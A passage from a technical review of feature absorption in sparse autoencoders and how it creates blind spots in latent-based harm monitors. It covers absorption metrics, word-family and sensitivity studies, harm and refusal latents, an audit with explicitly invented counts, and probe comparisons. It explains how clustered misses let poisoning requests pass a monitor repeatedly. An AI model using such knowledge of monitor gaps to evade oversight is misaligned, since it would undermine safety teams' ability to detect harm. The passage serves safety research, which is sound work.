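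The decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, compared with about 0.71 between a fully absorbing latent and the parent direction in the toy proof. The S direction therefore accounts for only about 1.4% of the column's squared length, and the rest presumably represents other information about "short". If harm is absorbed in the same way, a latent that has absorbed it could look like an ordinary latent for a word, and a search for decoder columns that point strongly towards harm would miss it.

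### The absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter, which they calculate as follows:

1. Train k-sparse probes on the latents, with $k$ rising from 1 to 15. Each additional latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as a main latent.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 of them, take a random sample of 200.
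3. Estimate how much ablating each latent would change $m$ on those tokens, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to real ablation.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

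The first step prevents the metric from counting feature splitting as absorption. For example, one SAE has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Using both instead of one raises F1 by about 0.08, and any further latent adds less than 0.01. Both therefore count as main latents, so the metric doesn't record a miss when the lowercase latent does not fire on "London".

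Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the data, but they report similar results across a fairly wide range of values: 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 jump, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. Passing the cosine filter is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can easily have a cosine similarity of 0.025. The filter avoids running compute-heavy ablations on latents that obviously don't qualify, and the ablation then shows whether the model uses the latents that remain.

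The rate is probably an underestimate. If two latents share the absorbed direction, neither may have a clear lead, and the token isn't counted as absorption. A token also isn't counted if a main latent fires even weakly. This excludes every case of partial absorption, such as the toy model's parent latent firing at 0.22.

The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies first-letter information from the word to the position where it will give its answer. Changing the activation at the word then has almost no effect on the answer, so the metric would detect no absorption even if every S word were affected. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't confirm it with ablation.

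### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation so that their benchmark could cover every layer. Their version measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. For a latent with activation $a_i$ and unit decoder direction $d_i$, the contribution along the unit probe direction $p$ is $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total from other latents with positive contributions. If the probe classifies a token correctly and $M$ is smaller than the whole activation's projection on $p$, the token's score is

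$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

All other tokens score zero, and the SAE's absorption score is the average over the tokens the probe gets right. In the toy case where the parent latent supplied 0.22 of the parent direction and the child latent 0.78, the score would be 0.78, whereas the original metric would count no absorption. Karvonen and colleagues made the change partly because most of the absorption they had found in some SAEs was partial, spread over several latents, or both.

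This evidence is weaker, because a latent may write the S direction without the model using it. The formula can also require minimum values of $A$ and of each latent's cosine similarity with the probe, but the published settings make both thresholds as loose as possible. If a main latent supplies 95% of the S direction and twelve unrelated latents each happen to add 1%, the score is about 0.11, even though nothing like the "short" case has occurred. The scores are therefore better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many cases a latent misses.

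It is also unclear how much the scores would vary if the measurement were repeated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench metrics and concluded that two of them should not be used to evaluate SAEs. It left out the absorption metric because that metric is meant to diagnose a specific failure, not to measure general quality.

### Width, sparsity and missed cases

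On both metrics, absorption generally increases as SAEs get wider or sparser. The effect of width makes sense because a wider SAE has room for more latents for individual words, each of which can take over some of the letter's cases. Chanin and colleagues found no clear pattern by layer but large differences between letters. They also found absorption in their Qwen and Llama SAEs, including TopK SAEs.

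Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested 36 SAEs from SAEBench on 168,964 tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a token as absorbed if the letter's main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. In TopK SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, the average absorption rate over the 26 letters was 22% to 32%. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

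But a higher L0 creates a different problem. The table shows three of their TopK SAEs, each with 65k latents. The third column gives the probability that a main latent fires when a more specific latent for the same letter fires, and the last column gives the share of all tokens absorbed.

| L0 | Precision of the main latent | Main latent fires with a specific one | Letters on which the main latent mostly fires | Tokens absorbed |
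|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 41% |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 8.9 | 0% |

At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears, but the main latent for a typical letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. A harm latent that behaved this way would rarely miss a poisoning, but it would raise so many false alarms that a safety team would probably ignore it.

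Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemma Scope. Main latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparse SAEs, and the reverse in dense ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against treating these values as optimal because the best L0 varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best in the sparsest SAEs. A single L0 may therefore not suit every concept a safety team wants to monitor, such as harm and deception.

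A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee good recall. In the ReLU SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested, the rate never exceeded 7.8%, but in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. These SAEs had no real latent for the letter, so there was little for other latents to absorb. Across all 36 SAEs, the correlation between the absorption rate and the share of tokens missed was only 0.15.

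### Are absorbing latents really children?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, rather than a child feature taking over cases from its parent, which has been the explanation so far. They treat each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires, and they place one latent below another if at least 70% of its tokens also activate the other. They argue that if absorbing latents were children, they should lie below the main latent. The 31 SAEs with any absorbing latents had 7,067 in total. None lay below its main latent, and 99.99% were incomparable with it, meaning that neither lay below the other.

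The figure of 99.99% can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the original theory also predicts that absorbing latents will usually be incomparable with main latents. For example, the concept "short" is a perfect child of "starts with S", but latent 6510 doesn't fire on tokens where latent 1085 has absorbed the "starts with S" feature. The two latents therefore fire on different tokens and are incomparable under the 70% rule. The same is true in the toy model, where a parent latent and a fully absorbing child latent never fire together, even though the child implies the parent by construction.

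Comparing the absorbing latents with the letter itself is a better test, and it gives the challenge more force. In the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the letter in question. In one TopK SAE with 4k latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone accounted for 306. Only 56% of the tokens that activate latent 2108 start with S. The rest contain "st" somewhere else, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". The main latent doesn't match its letter perfectly either. It responds to something more like an S near the start of the token. The two latents overlap on tokens such as "stasis", where the SAE uses the more specific one.

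Even this evidence has a weakness, because it counts every token in the vocabulary once. Many absorbing latents cover a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". Only some of these start with H, but "home" is far more common than "zuhause" in mostly English training text, so the latent may imply the letter H much more reliably there than a count of vocabulary items suggests. This objection is weaker for latent 2108, because strings like "isStatic" are common in code.

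The experiments also cover only one task, on isolated tokens, and the researchers set the 70% threshold by hand. They added the count that supports the "near the start" reading after seeing their first results. Still, latent 2108 is hard to explain as a strict child of S, so the original account is at least incomplete.

It also bears on a prediction from the toy models. According to the formula for loose implication, if a child often occurs without its parent, the parent latent should fire weakly instead of not at all. Yet the main latent for S didn't fire at all on the 306 tokens that latent 2108 absorbed. A likely reason is the cut-off in TopK SAEs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the main latent's score before the cut-off on tokens where a specific latent fired and the main latent didn't. In SAEs that keep 20 latents, this score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens, compared with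 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder was responding to the letter, but other latents had higher scores. The main latent usually ranked far below the cut-off. In SAEs that keep 80 latents or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

The misses are the same under both explanations, and they matter more for a monitor than which explanation is right. But the explanation affects how to look for absorbing latents. A researcher who searched only among latents that usually fire together with the main one would have found none of the 7,067. Counting the tokens of a letter on which a specific latent fires and no main latent does is simpler and worked much better. Across the TopK SAEs, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based absorption rate.

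Missed tokens are hard to recover even after the absorbing latents have been found. In the TopK SAE with 65k latents and an L0 of 40, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Adding all of them to the detector would still leave many misses, because absorption explained 50% to 71% of the tokens that the main latents missed in wide, sparse TopK SAEs. Some of the remaining misses were Indonesian verbs, whose first letters the model itself represents only weakly.

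### From letters to harm

The spelling experiments show that absorption also happens outside toy models. But the rates they measured can't be applied to harm features, and it isn't obvious whether those features should be more or less prone to absorption.

Absorption may be less common in harm features than in spelling features. Every token starting with S is also part of some particular word, so there is often a specific latent available to absorb the spelling feature. Harm can come from a combination of ordinary words. "Put this in her tea" is alarming only in context, and the SAE may have no specific latent that could absorb the harm direction. But if overlap between concepts is enough to cause absorption, the loose connection between poison and harm gives less protection than we would expect from the toy models. Both arguments are inferences from spelling and theory.

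Absorption is also harder to measure for harm. The original metric needs a task that the model answers with a single token, and harm has no obvious equivalent. The SAEBench version needs only labels and a probe, but labels for harm are disputed. If most of the harmful texts used to train the probe are also angry, the probe's direction will partly represent anger, and the metric could count a latent that tracks angry language as one that has absorbed harm. Karvonen and colleagues found that even the spelling results changed substantially in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, probably because it represents spelling less well.

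*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter benchmark from spelling to meaning, using families of concepts in GPT-2, an older language model. Its first-letter test includes a letter only if the linear probe for it reaches an F1 above 0.6, a precaution that would also be sensible in tests of harm concepts.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared hand-written word lists, such as weekdays and months, with the broader groups they belong to, such as "time". In 60% of these comparisons, the smallest latent covering most of the list did not lie inside the smallest one covering most of the group. For random subsets of the group, the figure was 13%. This shows that latents for meaning don't follow human categories neatly, but it doesn't measure absorption. In most of their comparisons between nested concepts, the broad latent still fired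 on at least 70% of the narrower concept's tokens.

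## Studies of meaning, harm and ethics: is the same gap there?

No study appears to have measured absorption in a broad harm latent, or in a latent for any moral concept. Researchers have found many latents related to toxicity, refusal and safety, but they mostly wanted latents to interpret or edit, which doesn't require counting the harmful texts on which a latent doesn't activate. The closest measurements concern weekdays, animals and other groups of ordinary words.

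### Absorption in families of words

Dalili and Mahdavi ran these tests in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They replaced the 26 letters of the spelling benchmark with ten families of 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected natural occurrences of the members from the Pile, a large text collection, and trained a linear probe for each family on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They then used sparse probes to identify the main latents, much as in the spelling test.

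They report two scores, which the table gives for SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, averaged over three training runs. *Full absorption* is the share of tokens on which every main latent is inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the family's direction. *Mean absorption* works like the SAEBench score, so it also counts partial absorption. The third type in the table, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested sets of latents so that the smallest set has to reconstruct the activations by itself.

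| Type of SAE | Full, first letters | Full, families | Mean, first letters | Mean, families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 22.8% | 25.0% | 21.7% | 52.7% |
| Batch TopK | 21.4% | 29.6% | 25.3% | 55.2% |
| Matryoshka | 35.0% | 25.2% | 37.5% | 46.4% |
| Subspace groups | 8.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 23.9% |

In the first three rows, full absorption is about as common for families of words as for first letters, so the gap isn't limited to spelling. Mean absorption is higher for families in all three rows, and about twice as high in two. The ranking of the three designs is unreliable because the TopK scores for families varied widely between training runs (standard deviations were 14 percentage points for full absorption and 18 for mean absorption).

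In the spelling experiments, sparser SAEs generally absorbed more. Dalili and Mahdavi found the opposite for mean family absorption, which rose from 49% to 66% in batch TopK SAEs and from 32% to 59% in Matryoshka SAEs when they raised L0 from 60 to 240. Full absorption stayed between 18% and 30% in all three ordinary designs. Mean family absorption may have risen because, when more latents are active, more of them write some of the family's direction. Choosing a less sparse SAE would not have closed the gap.

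These families are still very different from harm, because a single word is enough to decide membership and nobody disputes the answer. The animals family is the most similar to harm in form because it is an open category with many subtypes, but averages over ten families can't show whether open categories do better or worse than short, closed lists.

### Groups of latents instead of single ones

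Dalili and Mahdavi's own explanation for fragmented concepts doesn't depend on parents and children. They argue that some features fill several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, a larger open model, the months form a ring, and no single direction can represent both that a word is a month and which month it is. Suppose a feature fills $d$ dimensions and the SAE spends at most $k$ latents on it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, if the feature takes a rich enough range of values, the number of latents needed to keep the error below a small $\varepsilon$ is at least

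$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the size of the feature's part of the activation and $C$ is a constant. If harm filled three dimensions and the SAE used one latent at a time for it, halving the permitted error would multiply this lower bound by four. The SAE would then need many narrow latents, each covering a small region of harm, even if poisoning and theft were not separate features in the model at all. The theorem predicts splitting. It doesn't say that one latent will keep a general label while missing some of its cases.

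To reduce absorption, they sort the latents into groups of six that switch on together, and limit the number of active groups. A group for weekdays can change its internal mix between Monday and Friday without switching off. In the table, this roughly halves mean family absorption compared with the best ordinary design. Reconstruction is slightly worse. On a scale where 100% means the language model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations, the groups score 98.7% and the other designs at least 99.6%. Groups are also a little harder to describe, scoring 83% on the automated description test, compared with 86% to 88% for the other designs.

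The family comparison favours the groups, though, because it counts a whole group as one unit, giving it six latents that can register a weekday where an ordinary unit has one. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six latents to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka score. The first-letter test is stricter because it scores every latent separately in all designs. The group design had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine combinations of width and L0 that they tried, but the lowest mean absorption in only four.

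Counting the group as a unit may be reasonable for monitoring, because the length of the group's combined output is still a single number. The group also keeps information about subtypes. From six latents' worth of activations, a simple classifier identified the family member (for example, which weekday) 86% of the time with the groups and 69% with the best ordinary design. A harm group with this property could be used both to detect harm and to distinguish poisoning from theft. A group can be broad, since one in GPT-2 covered days, months, years and seasons, but it is unknown whether training would gather the varieties of harm into one group.

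### Latents that miss text like their own examples

The sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues covers latents of every kind instead of a chosen list of concepts. It found that some latents don't fire on new text that people can hardly distinguish from the examples that activate them, which is a more basic failure than missing a whole subtype.

Most of the analysis concerns one Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that passed two filters. Each latent had to activate on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens of text, and at least 90% of those passages had to still activate it when cut to ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then read 15 passages for each latent and wrote ten new passages.

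They deliberately left descriptions of the latent out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. A label like "harm" could have the same problem, because a language model might easily give it to a latent that tracks something narrower.

Of the 82 highly interpretable latents that fired on at most half of their ten new passages, 23 fired on two or fewer. Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24).

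To check whether the language model had simply written passages that didn't fit the concept, Tian and colleagues had people rate 102 passages without knowing where each one came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latent, the raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The sample is small, but the ratings make it unlikely that badly written passages explain most of the misses.

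Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65k latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues also found this decline in all seven designs they tested on smaller SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. The averages describe fairly common latents with simple triggers, because the filters removed about half of the latents in the 65k SAEs and 79% in the largest ones.

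Absorption would produce this pattern if it grew with width and sparsity, as it generally did in the spelling experiments. But the pattern could also arise because a latent depends on a detail of wording that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed, or because its activation falls just below a threshold. Tian and colleagues did not look for other latents carrying the missing direction, so their figures can't be read as absorption rates. They also did not report results for harm latents, and mention a latent for "harmful requests" only as an illustration.

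### Latents for toxicity, refusal and safety

Researchers who search for harm-related latents usually find several. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used gradients to find latents relevant to chosen outputs in a GPT-2 SAE with 131,072 latents, and found narrow ones for profanity and for child sexual content. One method in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) was to feed an SAE a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and take the five latents that fired most strongly. Both searches start with latents that respond, which works well for finding something to edit, but the results would be the same even if those latents failed to fire on a politely worded threat.

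A general latent may also track something other than harm. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derived a separate set of latents for each of seven categories of harmful request, and concluded that the latents shared across categories were closely tied to refusal, while the category-specific ones encoded harmful concepts. If that holds more widely, the most general "harm" latent in a chat model could be a latent for declining requests. It might then not activate on a news report about a poisoning, because the report contains no request to refuse.

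Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets, where one response in each pair was marked as preferred, and then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a reward model's activations. For each latent $i$ they added up its activations on the preferred responses, $h_i^+$, and on the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

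$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all latents. GPT-4o rated the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, for their relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only those rated 5 left 32 latents.

The top-ranked latent, 1472, has a very broad label, covering content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Shi and colleagues still used all 32 latents to score the safety of a response, adding the activations of those associated with safe behaviour and subtracting the activations of those associated with unsafe behaviour.

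Even a list of 32 latents may leave out some of the most useful ones. The constant $C$ stops rare latents from getting extreme scores by chance, but it also lowers the ranking of narrow latents. Suppose a poisoning latent fires only on rejected responses and its total activation is a tenth of the average. Its score would be $-0.1/1.1$, about $-0.09$, whereas latent 1472 scores 0.59. If poisoning had been absorbed, the latent carrying it could easily be missing from the list.

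Oddly, latent 1472 supposedly detects the promotion of harm but has a positive score of 0.59, which by the formula means it was at least 3.9 times as active on preferred responses as on rejected ones. It may activate on refusals that name the harm they are refusing to help with, or the published figure may be an absolute value. GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings for more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen latents, but the raters worked from passages that activated the latents, so their agreement doesn't show how often the latents failed to activate when they should have.

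### Does harm form a hierarchy?

Absorption as Chanin and colleagues originally explained it requires a parent feature, and it isn't certain that language models have one for harm.

The best evidence for a parent harm direction comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025). They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then calculated how many directions are needed to account for 95% of the variation among the probes' weights, measured by squared singular values. At every layer but one, a single direction was enough. If the 55 probes had equal length and every pair was equally similar, this would require a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between each pair. The result looks like a strong parent direction with only small differences between the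 children.

Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also highly accurate, so the activations must contain information about harm in more than one direction, even if a single direction is enough to detect most of it.

The similarity of the probes may have a simpler explanation. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, with ten prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the safe baseline. If every probe used the same ten safe prompts, they could be similar partly because they all learned what Alpaca instructions look like.

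By contrast, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, interpret their results as support for several moral dimensions over a single one based on harm. They contrasted Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with a rival theory that reduces moral judgement to perceived harm. To get a direction for each foundation, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average over comparison scenarios. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts with human labels. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated relevant posts from the baseline.

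The separation was sometimes slight. The reported AUC was above 0.55 in every case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The choice of comparison scenarios also matters. Comparing each foundation with the other four subtracts whatever all five have in common, which might include harm. Comparing each with breaches of social convention instead would leave any shared harm component in all five directions. Separate directions for the five foundations are therefore compatible with a general harm direction, and the two studies don't really contradict each other.

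Yu and colleagues also picked out the ten latents whose decoder columns were closest to each foundation's direction. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some of the care latents responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, which looks like splitting. This method can't detect gaps in either kind, because in the toy proof a fully absorbed latent keeps a perfect decoder column and the fault is in its encoder row. Their main evidence that the latents are relevant to morality is successful steering, but steering along a decoder column works whether or not the latent fires by itself.

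Harm concepts may not form a strict hierarchy. Poisoning a business partner is both an injury and a betrayal, so it has at least two parent concepts, and a latent for it could in principle absorb either or both. People also disagree about what counts as harm. One of the 55 kinds of harm that Shah and colleagues used is tax planning, much of which is legal, so a harm latent that doesn't fire on a question about tax allowances is arguably correct.

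If a model has no general harm feature, a latent labeled "harm" may instead track a few common kinds of harm, or refusal. The harms it misses are then not examples of absorption, because there is no general feature for more specific latents to absorb.

### Four causes of a miss

A harm latent that is silent on a harmful text may be silent for any of the following reasons.

| Cause | Example | What might fix it |
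|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A poisoning latent writes the harm direction in place of the harm latent | An SAE trained to avoid absorption, or a probe |
| Splitting | Violence and poisoning have separate latents, and the researchers picked only the first | Adding the other latent to the detector |
| Missing latent | The model represents a rare kind of fraud as harmful, but the SAE doesn't reconstruct it | A wider SAE, or a probe |
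| A label the model doesn't share | The latent tracks violent confrontation, and the researchers called it "harm" | A narrower label and a different detector for the rest |

To separate them, it helps to work out where the harm direction goes. Let $p$ be the harm probe's direction with length 1, and let $e$ be the part of the activation $a$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

$$a \cdot p = M + O + b_{dec} \cdot p + e \cdot p$$

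where $M$ is what the main latents contribute along $p$, $O$ is what all the other latents contribute, and the bias term is the same for every text. On a missed text, $M$ is zero. If one other latent accounts for much of $O$, the cause is absorption or splitting. A large $e \cdot p$ means that the SAE has lost the harm direction, so the latent is missing. If $a \cdot p$ is no larger than it is for harmless texts, the model may simply not represent the text as harmful.

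Absorption and splitting can look identical on a single text, because in both cases a different latent carries the direction. The spelling benchmark counts a latent as a main one if adding it clearly improves detection. For harm, this rule could go wrong in either direction, depending on the mix of test texts. If a third of the texts are about poisoning, adding the poisoning latent will greatly improve the score, and it will count as a main latent. If only 1% are, adding it will barely change the score, and the general harm latent's failure to fire on those texts will count as absorption.

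The mismatched label is the hardest cause to establish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a concept as a set of texts and distinguish the sets people define from the sets a model's units induce. They show that the latent that best matches a human concept need not have that concept as its own best description. So the latent that best detects harm may be best described as "violent confrontation". A probe alone isn't enough to settle this, because it may combine several narrower features into a harm score even if the model doesn't represent harm as a single concept.

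### An audit with invented counts

Suppose researchers want to measure how often a broad harm latent fails to activate on harmful texts. They collect 1,000 harmful texts, train a probe on separate data, and find the main latents. The probe correctly classifies 950 of the texts. On 190 of these, every main latent is inactive. On 120 of the 190, another latent supplies at least 40% of the probe direction, the threshold that Dalili and Mahdavi used.

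The absorption rate is $120/950$, or 12.6%. The other 70 misses, 7.4% of the 950, need a different explanation. Some may involve several latents that each supply less than 40%, as Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption is often shared in this way. The rest could come from missing latents or a label that doesn't fit. The main latents have a recall of 80% on the 950 texts. On all 1,000, their recall is between 76% and 81%, depending on how many of the 50 texts that the probe missed activate a main latent.

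An absorption rate of 12.6% might seem tolerable. The same counts could break down as follows:

| Kind of harm | Texts | Probe right | Main latents silent | Absorbed | Other misses | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and threats | 400 | 392 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 1% |
| Theft and fraud | 350 | 340 | 34 | 16 | 18 | 5% |
| Psychological abuse | 150 | 123 | 64 | 28 | 36 | 23% |
| Poisoning | 100 | 95 | 76 | 72 | 4 | 76% |
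| All | 1,000 | 950 | 190 | 120 | 70 | 12.6% |

The latent detects violence well but misses most texts about poisoning. The overall miss rate mostly reflects how many texts of each kind the researchers happened to collect. If they gave the four kinds equal weight, it would be 26%. For someone who wants help with poisoning, the relevant miss rate is 76%, because all of their requests will be about poisoning.

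Nearly all the poisoning misses in the breakdown come from absorption, so a researcher could examine which latents carry the harm direction in those cases. Most of the misses on psychological abuse have other causes, so a different SAE might do little to reduce them. The latent may track physical danger, in which case its label is wrong.

An audit like this one needs many texts for each kind of harm. If a latent fires on all ten texts about one kind of harm, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 100 texts and no misses, the limit falls to about 3%. Shah and colleagues used ten prompts for each of 55 kinds of harm in their experiments, which would be too few for this purpose.

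The probe also makes errors. In the table, it misses 27 of the 150 texts about psychological abuse, more than half of all its misses, and the absorption rate excludes these texts. If the main latents don't fire on any of the 27, they miss 61% of the abuse texts, not the 52% the audit would report. An audit can therefore make the latents look best on the kinds of text that both they and the probe miss.

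Real harm probes can be much worse than this invented one. The probes that Shah and colleagues trained averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same source, but only 65% on prompts from other datasets, where the safe examples were mathematics problems. Some also responded to unrelated words. At layer 16, the three words that scored highest on the weapons probe were "Talal", "the" and "Halifax". Researchers who used such a probe as the reference might wrongly conclude that a latent for Canadian place names had absorbed the harm feature.

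Better training data would help, but two accurate probes can still give different results for which latents are absorbing. Shah and colleagues removed the first probe's direction and could still train a second accurate probe on what remained. A latent might supply 60% of the first direction and none of the second, so it would pass the 40% threshold only with the first probe. An audit could test for this by repeating the count with probes trained on different collections of harmful and harmless text, and reporting the range of absorption rates for each kind of harm.

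## Monitoring trials: how single latents and probes detect harm

A monitor usually judges a whole text, so it can miss some harmful tokens as long as it catches others. Suppose a harm latent misses 20% of harmful tokens, and a text contains ten harmful tokens. If the misses are independent, the latent misses all ten in only about one in ten million such texts, because $0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$. If instead the missed 20% are exactly the harmful tokens about poisoning, recall per token is still 80%, but the monitor misses every text that is only about poisoning.

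Absorption clusters misses in this way because a passage that activates the poisoning latent on one token will probably activate it on others. Even if the harm latent fired on one poisoning token in ten, 35% of texts with ten such tokens would still go undetected. People can also exploit a clustered gap repeatedly, since someone who gets one request about poisoning past the monitor can expect the next one to get past it too.

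### What an overall score can hide

A monitor can have high overall recall and still miss an entire type of harm. For example, if 50 of 1,000 harmful texts are about poisoning and the monitor detects only the other 950, its recall is 95% overall but 0% on poisoning.

Many monitoring trials report AUROC instead of recall. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It can hide a missing subtype too, because the overall figure is a weighted average:

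$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_s w_s\,\text{AUROC}_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of harmful texts that belong to subtype $s$, and $\text{AUROC}_s$ compares those texts with the same harmless ones. If the monitor ranks 95% of the harmful texts above every harmless text but gives the other 5%, the poisoning texts, the same score of zero as the harmless ones, its AUROC is still $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$, which most readers would call excellent.

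A high enough overall AUROC rules out large gaps. If it is 0.999, any subtype that makes up 5% of the harmful texts must have an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a subtype that makes up 0.2% could be detected no better than chance, and the overall AUROC doesn't measure performance on subtypes missing from the test set.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A dense probe, which is an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation, has more freedom to fit accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that uses only a few latents. They therefore expected the probe with few latents to work better on unfamiliar requests.

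The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Two kinds of alteration were meant to make the task harder. Some harmful requests had added text meant to get past the model's refusals, and some harmful-looking requests were turned into innocuous tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. A request with harmful intent was labeled harmful whether or not the model complied. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850, from other datasets and with other alterations, tested the detectors out of distribution, on requests unlike those in training. The probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model, and generally took the highest activation over all the tokens in a request.

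| Detector | On familiar kinds of request | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit the training set | Worse than the dense probe, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |
| Probe on about 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |

Smith and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which they suspected had been trained on too little chat text to learn the relevant latents. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

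The improvement from one latent to 20 could come from either absorption or splitting. Smith and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance hardly changed on familiar requests, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. Absorption is unlikely to explain this loss, because an absorbing latent still adds the harm direction to the reconstruction. The SAE seems more likely to have dropped or distorted information that the probe needed. If the scores are AUROCs, a fall of 0.048 is equivalent to nearly 10% of the harmful requests becoming indistinguishable from harmless ones, although the real damage may be spread more evenly.

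Smith and colleagues suspect that a mixture of problems explains the SAEs' poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts badly or lack latents for some of them. Its latents may also capture accidental patterns as readily as real signs of harm. These explanations overlap with the four causes of a miss in the audit above. Smith and colleagues mention absorption as a known flaw in SAEs, but they didn't test whether it caused these results or break down the misses by type of harm.

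The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two classes was a question-mark detector, which worked because only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. The researchers then cleaned up the formatting, which also stopped the dense probe from learning the same shortcut. Still, a safety team with about 4,000 labelled requests would have done much better on this task with a dense probe than with any single latent.

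### The argument over what the test proves

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research, partly because of these results. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing doesn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed them perfectly into understandable latents, a probe on a few of those latents might generalise no better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use.

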